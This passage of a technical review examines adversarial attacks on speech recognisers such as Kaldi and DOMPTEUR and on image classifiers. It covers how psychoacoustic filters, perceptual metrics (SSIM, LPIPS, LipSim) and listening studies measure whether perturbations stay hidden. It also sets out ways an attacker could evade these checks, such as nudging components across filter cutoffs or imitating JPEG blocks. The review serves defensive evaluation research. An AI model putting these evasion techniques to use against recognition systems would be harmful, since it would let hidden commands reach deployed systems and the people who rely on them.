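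MP3 compression failed as a defense, much as JPEG had. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the straight-through method to make perturbations that still worked after MP3 compression, but with about 15 dB more distortion, or 5.6 times the amplitude. They did not test listeners on these louder versions. The older attack in the table above is theirs, without the extra 15 dB, and people already heard noise in most of those recordings. MP3 may therefore have made attacks more audible without stopping them.

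Schönherr and colleagues briefly considered training a recogniser on MP3 audio, but expected that this would only shift the weakness into the audible range. Three years later, a team that included several of them made that shift its goal.

DOMPTEUR, the system that Eisenhofer and colleagues built, changes Kaldi in three ways:

1. It splits the recording into short frames and computes the strength S of every frequency in every frame. It also computes the hearing threshold H for each, using the model from the MPEG-1 audio standard, and sets to zero every component for which S ≤ H + Φ.
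2. A band-pass filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, where speech carries little information.
3. The developers retrain the recogniser from scratch on recordings filtered in this way, about 81 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*.

The interpretation of the results depends on the margin Φ. At Φ = 0, the filter removes only components that are inaudible according to the model of hearing. At Φ = 12 dB, it also removes components with up to 16 times the energy people need to hear them. A larger margin makes the filter coarser, like a lower JPEG quality factor, so it no longer follows the limits of hearing.

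Retraining kept the loss of accuracy for ordinary users small. On 333 clean test sentences, unmodified Kaldi had a word error rate of 5.90%. The band-pass filter alone lowered it to 5.55%. With both filters, the rate was 6.10% at a margin of zero and 7.83% at 14 dB.

Eisenhofer and colleagues also tested each system on the other's kind of input. Unmodified Kaldi's error rate rose to 8.74% on filtered recordings. They conclude that it had relied on inaudible sounds, but some of the rise could be because zeroed components are unlike anything in Kaldi's training data. The DOMPTEUR result is easier to interpret. Its error rate rose only from 6.10% to 6.33% when they switched off the hearing-threshold filter, so the retrained network makes little use of what the filter removes, at least in unattacked recordings.

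### What the adaptive attack achieved at each margin

Eisenhofer and colleagues built the adaptive attack from the one by Schönherr and colleagues, leaving out the hiding and computing the gradient through both filters. They tried to make the recogniser transcribe each of 50 recordings, about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". They ran the attack for up to 2,000 steps at each of four learning rates, which set the size of the steps, and kept the least noisy successful result for each recording.

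They measured noise with the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the original sound with that of the perturbation in each 16-millisecond segment and averages the results in decibels. Lower values mean more noise, and below zero the perturbation has more energy than the speech. The last two columns of the table show differences from the two attacks on unmodified Kaldi.

| System and attack | Successes out of 50 | Mean signal-to-noise ratio | Extra noise compared with the unhidden attack on Kaldi | Extra noise compared with the hidden attack on Kaldi |
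|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, no hiding | 50 | 5.80 dB | – | – |
| Kaldi, with hiding | 37 | 8.71 dB | – | – |
| DOMPTEUR, margin 0 dB | 50 | 3.36 dB | 2.44 dB | 5.35 dB |
| DOMPTEUR, margin 3 dB | 50 | 0.85 dB | 4.95 dB | 7.86 dB |
| DOMPTEUR, margin 6 dB | 46 | −4.71 dB | 10.51 dB | 13.42 dB |
| DOMPTEUR, margin 9 dB | 27 | −7.14 dB | 12.94 dB | 15.85 dB |
| DOMPTEUR, margin 12 dB | 2 | −15.62 dB | 21.42 dB | 24.33 dB |
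| DOMPTEUR, margin 13 dB | 2 | −13.71 dB | 19.51 dB | 22.42 dB |
| DOMPTEUR, margin 14 dB | 0 | – | – | – |

The headline figure of 24.33 dB comes from the tests at a 12 dB margin, where 48 of the 50 attacks on DOMPTEUR failed and the filter discarded a good deal that people can hear. It compares the average of the two successful attacks with the average of 37 hidden attacks on Kaldi, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker typically has to add.

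With the filter set to the true hearing thresholds (a margin of zero), an attacker who knew about it succeeded on every recording. The attack was only 2.44 dB noisier than one on Kaldi that made no attempt to hide. The filter did have some effect, since the original hidden attack never succeeded against DOMPTEUR.

The 6 dB margin gives the best evidence for the defence. Across 46 successful attacks at that margin, the perturbation had on average about three times the energy of the speech. Noise that strong would be very hard to miss, although the filter gets this result by also removing sounds up to 6 dB above the threshold.

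The band-pass filter contributed little. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested several bands without the hearing-threshold filter, and the noise stayed about the same, between 7.27 and 8.45 dB, because the attacker moved the perturbation into the remaining frequencies. In *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023), models defended by band-pass filters or other simple preprocessing had at most 4% robust accuracy under white-box attacks.

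At a margin of zero, attacks were even easier to embed in music than in speech. The attack on DOMPTEUR succeeded for all 50 pieces, compared with 45 on unmodified Kaldi, and needed 3.09 dB less noise than the unhidden attack on Kaldi. At a margin of 12 dB, it succeeded for only three pieces, with 21.32 dB more noise.

### Why a better attack might need less noise

At a margin of 14 dB, the attack failed on all 50 recordings. But the rules allowed the attacker to replace each recording with the spoken command, which DOMPTEUR would very probably have transcribed correctly, since it gets most ordinary sentences right at this margin. A successful perturbation therefore almost certainly existed for all 50 recordings, and the attack's failure to find one suggests gradient masking.

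This means that the search was weak at large margins, so an attacker may need less noise than the table shows. It does not refute DOMPTEUR's main claim that attacks have to be audible, since people can plainly hear a spoken command.

A likely cause is that the attack sets the gradient to zero for every component the filter removed. The attacker therefore can't tell from the gradient that a component just below the cutoff would reach the network in full if it were slightly stronger.

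If the hearing threshold at some frequency is 40 dB and the margin is 12 dB, the filter removes everything at that frequency up to 52 dB, including a component at 51.5 dB that people can hear.

If the attacker strengthens this component by 1 dB, its amplitude grows by 12% and it passes the filter. The added sound is only about 33 dB, which is below the hearing threshold, but the network now receives a 52.5 dB component where it previously received nothing. The attacker can also weaken a component just above the cutoff so that the filter removes it. JPEG's rounding produces the same kind of jump, and in both cases coarser filtering makes the jumps bigger. A large margin may therefore create a new way to hide an attack, although nobody has measured how many components of real speech lie close enough to the cutoff for this to matter, and overlapping frames would make them harder to adjust separately.

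The exact gradient does not reveal any of these jumps. Replacing the abrupt cutoff with a smooth curve, or using the straight-through method, would give a surrogate gradient that could reveal them.

The thresholds also hinder the attack because they depend on the sound. Noise that the attacker adds at one frequency can mask a neighbouring component and cause the filter to remove it. The published gradient treats the thresholds as fixed, and the code Eisenhofer and colleagues released recalculates them only after a set number of steps. Between updates, the attack optimises against an outdated filter. With large steps, this could make the noise louder, because each addition raises the thresholds that the next must exceed.

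Eisenhofer and colleagues also tried no learning rate larger than the one that worked best. At a margin of 9 dB, the four rates they tested, from smallest to largest, produced 4, 10, 20 and 23 successes. The pattern was similar at 0, 3 and 6 dB, with the largest rate succeeding most often each time. They note that the attack had converged, which their plot of the error rate supports, but an attack can converge on a poor solution. They themselves call for new attack strategies.

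As described, the adaptive attack also has no term that keeps the noise quiet. Existing techniques would allow two other attacks. One would combine knowledge of the filter with the hiding method and let the noise rise only slightly above the cutoff. The other would start from a spoken command, which the system already recognizes, and gradually turn it down.

### What the 355 listeners heard

Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 people online for MUSHRA, a standard test of audio quality. Participants heard several versions of the same recording and rated each from 0 (bad) to 100 (excellent), with the original available for comparison. They rated six sets of recordings, two each of speech, music and birdsong. Each set contained the unaltered original, a hidden attack on Kaldi, attacks on DOMPTEUR at margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB, and a deliberately noisier version known as the anchor.

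Which version people heard accounted for about 77% of the variation in ratings, and the effect held for all three types of sound and for both headphones and loudspeakers. These results are strong evidence that the versions differed audibly. However, the main statistical test pools all six versions, including the clean original and the anchor, and the study excluded anyone who could not tell those two apart. The large overall effect therefore does not by itself show that people could hear the attack at a margin of zero, where it succeeded every time.

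The listening test also used only recordings on which the attack had succeeded at 12 dB. In the main experiment, only two speech recordings met that condition, so the two speech sets presumably used those two. The test therefore provides little evidence about the typical attack at smaller margins.

Direct comparison with the original may also have made the noise easier to notice, as it did for Qin and colleagues' hidden attack. Noise with many times the energy of the speech would surely be obvious even in a recording heard on its own, but noise at a margin of zero might not be.

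Listeners can also notice noise without recognising an attack. Eisenhofer and colleagues ultimately want to force attackers to change a recording so much that people hear the command itself. They had participants rate sound quality but did not ask them whether they heard a command.

### Hearing-based attacks and defences since 2021

No one appears to have published a stronger attack on DOMPTEUR, so its noise figures still come only from the developers' own attack. No one seems to have retrained a current speech recogniser with a comparable filter either. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) tested a low-pass filter and a simple form of amplitude compression as defences on a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, but neither used a model of hearing thresholds.

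Hiding perturbations with masking thresholds, in contrast, still works on recent speech models. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) used these thresholds to attack four leading noise-removal systems and made their output unintelligible. The evidence includes transcription and listening tests with audio experts. Each attack needed access to the model's gradients and worked only on the model and recording it was made for. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) used the same kind of threshold, with allowances of 0 to 40 dB, to make a speech enhancement system output a different sentence. A network that cleans up speech is therefore not a safe substitute for a filter based on hearing.

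Neural audio codecs, which compress sound with trained networks, are probably the closest recent counterpart to DOMPTEUR. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) places several codecs in front of a speech recogniser and varies how coarsely they encode the sound. The apparent robustness of the combination depends on how the attacker formulates the attack, as it did for the learned image codecs that Räber and colleagues tested.

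## Measuring whether people can see the perturbation that remains

Once an attack has passed through a filter, the defender can still claim that people will see what the attacker did. Hardly any direct evidence supports this claim for images, and most papers rely on a computed score instead.

### Scores computed from pixel values

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Ayon Sen and three colleagues tested whether any Lp norm tracks how visible a change is, even though a norm depends only on the change and not on the image. Participants started with a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change until they just noticed it. They could return to the original at any time. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

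Two of the changes to the cat altered 288 red values each. Participants noticed the change at a median of 37 grey levels when the altered values lay around the eyes, and at 62 when they were scattered over the image. No Lp norm can account for this difference, because the two changes have the same size under every Lp norm at equal strength.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) does take the image into account. For two patches x and y with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₓᵧ, the usual form is

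SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)/(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁) × (2σₓᵧ + C₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)

Identical patches score 1. The constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images, prevent division by zero. Software computes the index in small windows and averages the results.

SSIM adds a rough account of masking, as the earlier example of grain in a sky and in leaves shows. Grain that shifts each pixel up or down by 8 grey levels adds a variance of 64. In a flat patch of sky, the original variance and the covariance are both zero, so the score is 58.5/(64 + 58.5), or 0.48. If the leaves have a standard deviation of 40 and the grain is unrelated to them, the score is 0.98.

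SSIM does not reproduce contrast sensitivity. On a flat patch, it gives fine grain and broader stripes the same score when their variance is the same, although people see the stripes much more easily. SSIM is also very sensitive to position. Sharif and colleagues found that a small photograph of a horse scored only 0.36 against a slightly transformed copy. A portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another person's face, higher than the 0.87 it scored against a copy with added noise.

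### Scores based on contrast thresholds or network features

Watson's pooled distance, described earlier, is a difference metric based on the CSF. The weighted signal-to-noise ratio (WSNR) is simpler and weights the error at each frequency by human sensitivity to that frequency. Most apparent distortion (MAD) estimates whether people can detect faint distortions and compares the overall appearance when distortions are obvious. Such metrics must assume a viewing distance, and uncertainty in the thresholds and the pooling makes their results uncertain too.

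Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, compared fifteen image metrics and three norms with human ratings. They perturbed twelve ImageNet photographs with six attacks at five strengths each. In a laboratory, 18 people saw each of the 360 results beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The rank correlation shows how well a measure puts the images in the same order as the ratings:

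| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 |
| PSNR (based on mean squared error) | 0.958 |
| L2 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| WSNR | 0.936 |
| L0 | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable and that most of the image metrics do better. Their table supports this for L∞, the norm used for the usual 8/255 budget, but not for L2, which orders the images better than every metric except MAD and PSNR. L2 ties with PSNR because, for images of the same size, each can be calculated from the other.

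This finding seems to contradict the experiment by Sen and colleagues because the two studies tested metrics against different requirements. The 360 images ranged from undetectable to severely damaged, and almost any measure that grows with the amount of noise will put such a range in roughly the right order. It is harder for a measure to give the same value to every change that people only just notice, which a visibility limit requires. The 3-norm came closest, but even its value varied considerably among those changes.

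LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares what happens inside a neural network when it receives two images. At each position in each layer, the calculation scales the network's activations to unit length and then adjusts for the size of the layer. If φ(x) is the list of all these numbers for image x, the distance is

d(x, x̂) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖₂

The original version also weights the activations to fit human judgements.

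Features from a classifier need to be used carefully as a measure of visibility, because adversarial perturbations are designed to change them. When participants in Sen's study just noticed a change to the macaw, scattered red dots had moved the features in a network's last hidden layer by a median of 1.8, and a PGD perturbation had moved them by 13.6. The distance between these features would therefore greatly overstate how visible the PGD perturbation was. LPIPS normalises its features and draws on several layers, so it may not fail as badly, but the experiment did not include it.

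### How the task affects the result

Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi tested LPIPS on adversarial images in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They showed online participants one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then another image for a second. Participants then said whether the two images were the same or different. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, which covered seven attacks at three strengths each. Participants called only 4.1% of identical pairs different.

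The share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with LPIPS computed using AlexNet, an early image classifier. Two of the seven attacks used LPIPS as their limit, so the correlation held under at least some optimisation against the metric. But it was calculated from averages for the 21 combinations of attack and strength, so it does not show that LPIPS can predict whether people will notice the change in a particular image.

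Participants also saw each image for only one second, which left no time to search for a faint pattern, and they could not zoom in. A "same" answer may mean that a participant saw no difference or was not confident enough to report one. The study therefore shows what people notice at a glance, which is less than they could find by searching.

The top score on Wang and colleagues' rating scale meant "almost imperceptible distortion", so participants who saw no distortion had no separate way to report that. Such ratings can show that one attack looks better than another, but not that its perturbation is invisible.

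Preference is an even less direct measure of whether people can see a perturbation. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) measured how often people preferred the altered image, with 50% as the ideal. For an ordinary iterative attack, preference fell from 49.7% to 33.2% as the average L∞ size of the perturbation rose to about a third of the full range. For attacks that made large changes to colour or texture, it stayed between 40.6% and 47.6%. These attacks can evidently produce natural-looking pictures, but people may like a recoloured bird and still notice that its colour has changed.

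In their L2 study, Sharif and colleagues asked participants to label 32 by 32 pixel photographs, either in their original form or perturbed by an L2 distance of 6. Participants labelled 93% of the originals and 89% of the attacked images correctly, a difference that was not statistically significant. But an L2 distance of 6 in such a small image is a root-mean-square change of about 28 grey levels, which would normally be obvious. When the researchers instead searched for perturbations that gave low SSIM at the same distance, accuracy fell to 57%.

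In the L0 study, a team member edited handwritten digits in a photo editor until the network misread them and people seemed likely to do the same. Changing about 4.5% of the pixels cut participants' accuracy from 95% to 3%. Participants still labelled 97% of digits correctly when an automated attack changed slightly more pixels.

An image can thus stay within a norm budget even though its correct answer has changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used this as an attack, altering digits so that people changed their answer but the network did not. Networks that were more robust to ordinary perturbations agreed with people less often on these images.

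### Perceptual metrics as budgets

Besides digits, Hameed and György tested SSIM as a budget against three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. The strongest kept 59.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, but with no minimum SSIM score, the SSIM attack succeeded against all three classifiers on every test image. Against the strongest, only 0.65% of the successful images scored below 0.7, the level at which Hameed and György could usually still recognise the object.

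They inspected the images and found that changes were not truly imperceptible even at SSIM scores of 0.95 or more. An SSIM limit of 0.7 is therefore a budget for keeping images recognisable, and nothing in the study supports using it to keep perturbations hidden. The score also depends on the data. Hameed and György found higher values on CIFAR-10 than on digits, even for larger perturbations, and attribute this to averaging over the colour channels.

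Laidlaw and colleagues use LPIPS to define the neural perceptual threat model. It allows every image x̂ for which

f(x̂) ≠ y and ‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖₂ ≤ ε

where y is the correct label. Because φ is itself a neural network, an attacker cannot enforce this limit by clipping pixel values. One of their two attacks, perceptual PGD, takes a step and then approximately projects the image back within the limit. The stronger one, the Lagrangian perceptual attack, maximises

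loss − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x̂) − φ(x)‖₂ − ε)

so there is no penalty inside the limit and a steadily growing one outside. The attack adjusts λ until it finds a misleading image within the limit.

Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack. For each training image, it searches for the change within the LPIPS limit that raises the classifier's loss most, then updates the classifier to reduce that loss. The faster attack skips the final projection and the search for the best λ, so some perturbed images fall outside the limit. The features φ can come from a fixed AlexNet or from the classifier being trained. If they come from the classifier, the metric changes as it learns.

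The developers tested the method on 100 ImageNet classes against five attacks that it had not trained on: L∞, L2, changes to JPEG coefficients, small spatial distortions and recolouring. They chose limits that had been about equally noticeable in the human study. The "all five" column counts an image only if the classifier withstood every one of the five:

| Training | No attack | L∞ | All five | Perceptual PGD | Lagrangian attack |
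|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual, own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 75.7% | 46.8% | 25.5% | 31.1% | 1.6% |

Training within a perceptual budget generalises better than training within a pixel norm, but it leaves almost no robustness to the strongest attack within that budget. A defender could report 32.5% or 2.4% for the same classifier, and the lower figure is the relevant one if the attacker may make any change within the LPIPS budget.

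### When the attacker targets the metric

In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked DreamSim, a newer metric that combines features from three large vision networks. Their perturbed images looked identical to the originals, yet the DreamSim distance between them was as large as for pictures with clearly different content. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes all neural perceptual metrics as vulnerable to adversarial attack.

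A metric that exaggerates changes is a problem for copy detection, because someone could make a stolen picture register as new. To get past a visibility check, an attacker needs the opposite error, in which the metric assigns a small distance to a visible change. Experiments on metrics should report the two errors separately.

There are two broad replies, hardening the metric and certifying it. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe R-LPIPS, which applies adversarial training to LPIPS, and E-LPIPS, which averages over random transformations of the image. Neither comes with a guarantee. LipSim does, because its feature network f is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output can never change by more than the L2 size of the change to its input. They train it to imitate DreamSim and then fine-tune it on human judgements of which of two images is closer to a reference. With outputs scaled to unit length,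 any perturbation δ satisfies

|d(x₁, x₂) − d(x₁ + δ, x₂)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂

LipSim can also certify its choice between two candidates, x₀ and x₁. The choice cannot change while the perturbation of the reference x is smaller than

R = |d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)| / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂

Both guarantees cover only very small changes. Because the outputs have unit length, the numerator of R cannot exceed its denominator, so R is at most 1. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, an L2 size of 1 is a root-mean-square change of about 0.66 grey levels. If every value changes by 8/255, the L2 size is about 12. The distance can never be more than 2, so the first inequality adds no information at that size.

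More importantly for a defender, the inequality sets an upper bound on the distance LipSim can assign to a small change, but no lower bound on the distance it must assign to a visible one. A few altered pixels around a cat's eyes have a small L2 norm, so LipSim must assign them a small distance even if people notice them.

### Influence without detection

All of these scores are based on the assumption that a change matters to people only if they can see it. Sharif and colleagues mention an experiment from the same year, by Elsayed and colleagues, in which adversarial examples misled people as well as networks. The perturbations were larger than most attackers use, so the result doesn't show that perturbations people can't see have the same effect. But it raises the possibility that someone who reports no difference between two images will still lean slightly towards the attacker's class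 when forced to choose.

If so, there is no single visibility threshold. The weakest change that shifts people's choices could be weaker than the weakest one they can pick out, which may be weaker than the weakest one they would report without prompting. A defender who relies on viewers to object needs the threshold for unprompted reports. To leave people's judgement completely untouched, an attacker has to stay below the threshold for shifting their choices.

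### The experiment that the defender's claim needs

The attack has to come first, because viewers can only judge the perturbations they are given. If f is the network, g the filter and V a visibility score, the attacker should solve

minimise V(x, x̂) subject to f(g(x̂)) ≠ y

PGD with a fixed budget is a different attack. It makes the network's error as large as possible and has no reason to use less than the full budget. The visibility of any particular attack is only an upper bound on what a better attacker would have to accept, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. A suitable experiment could run as follows:

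1. Attack the complete system with several surrogate gradients and restarts, and continue until the visibility score stops falling.
2. Repeat the search with different scores, such as SSIM, LPIPS and a CSF-based metric, so that the result does not depend on the flaws of one.
3. Let a small group of viewers choose the least visible successful version of each image. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 observers picked the five images closest to a source from up to 20 candidates. They agreed well with one another, and their ranking differed from that of the L1 norm.
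4. Run the same search on the same network without the filter. The defender's claim is that the filter makes attacks more visible, and only this comparison can test it.
5. Show new participants the original and the attacked image in random order and ask which one someone has altered. They should have as much time as they want and be free to zoom in and move closer.
6. Repeat the test without the original, mixing attacked photographs with clean ones and with ones that have ordinary compression damage.

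A forced choice, like the two-interval tests described earlier, avoids the bias caused by people's reluctance to report a doubtful difference. About 400 independent answers per condition would estimate the true rate to within five percentage points. Answers from the same person or about the same image are not independent, so a real study would need more.

The test without the original could give quite different results. Ho and Wookey suggest that attackers could hide perturbations even in smooth areas by imitating JPEG's 8 by 8 blocks, because people are used to such artefacts. Viewers might easily spot such a change when comparing the image with the original, but ignore it when they see the image alone.

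The study should also include every image in the sample. If the attack fails on an image, the experimenters can start from a photograph of another class and gradually blend it towards the original while the network still misclassifies it. Leaving out the failures would make the average selective, as it was for the two successful recordings in the DOMPTEUR listening test.

No published image filter appears to have undergone both halves of this experiment. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* comes closest among image defences, because its participants judged attacks on classifiers trained to resist those same attacks. But it tests adversarial training rather than a filter, its attacks had fixed limits, and participants saw the images only briefly. Among filters, JPEG has faced attacks with a perceptual objective. Hameed and György cite two, one using SSIM and one using a perceptual colour distance,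 and report that both worked well against simple defences of this kind. Räber and colleagues ran the most thorough adaptive attacks on filters built to look realistic, so their codecs would be good first candidates for this experiment.
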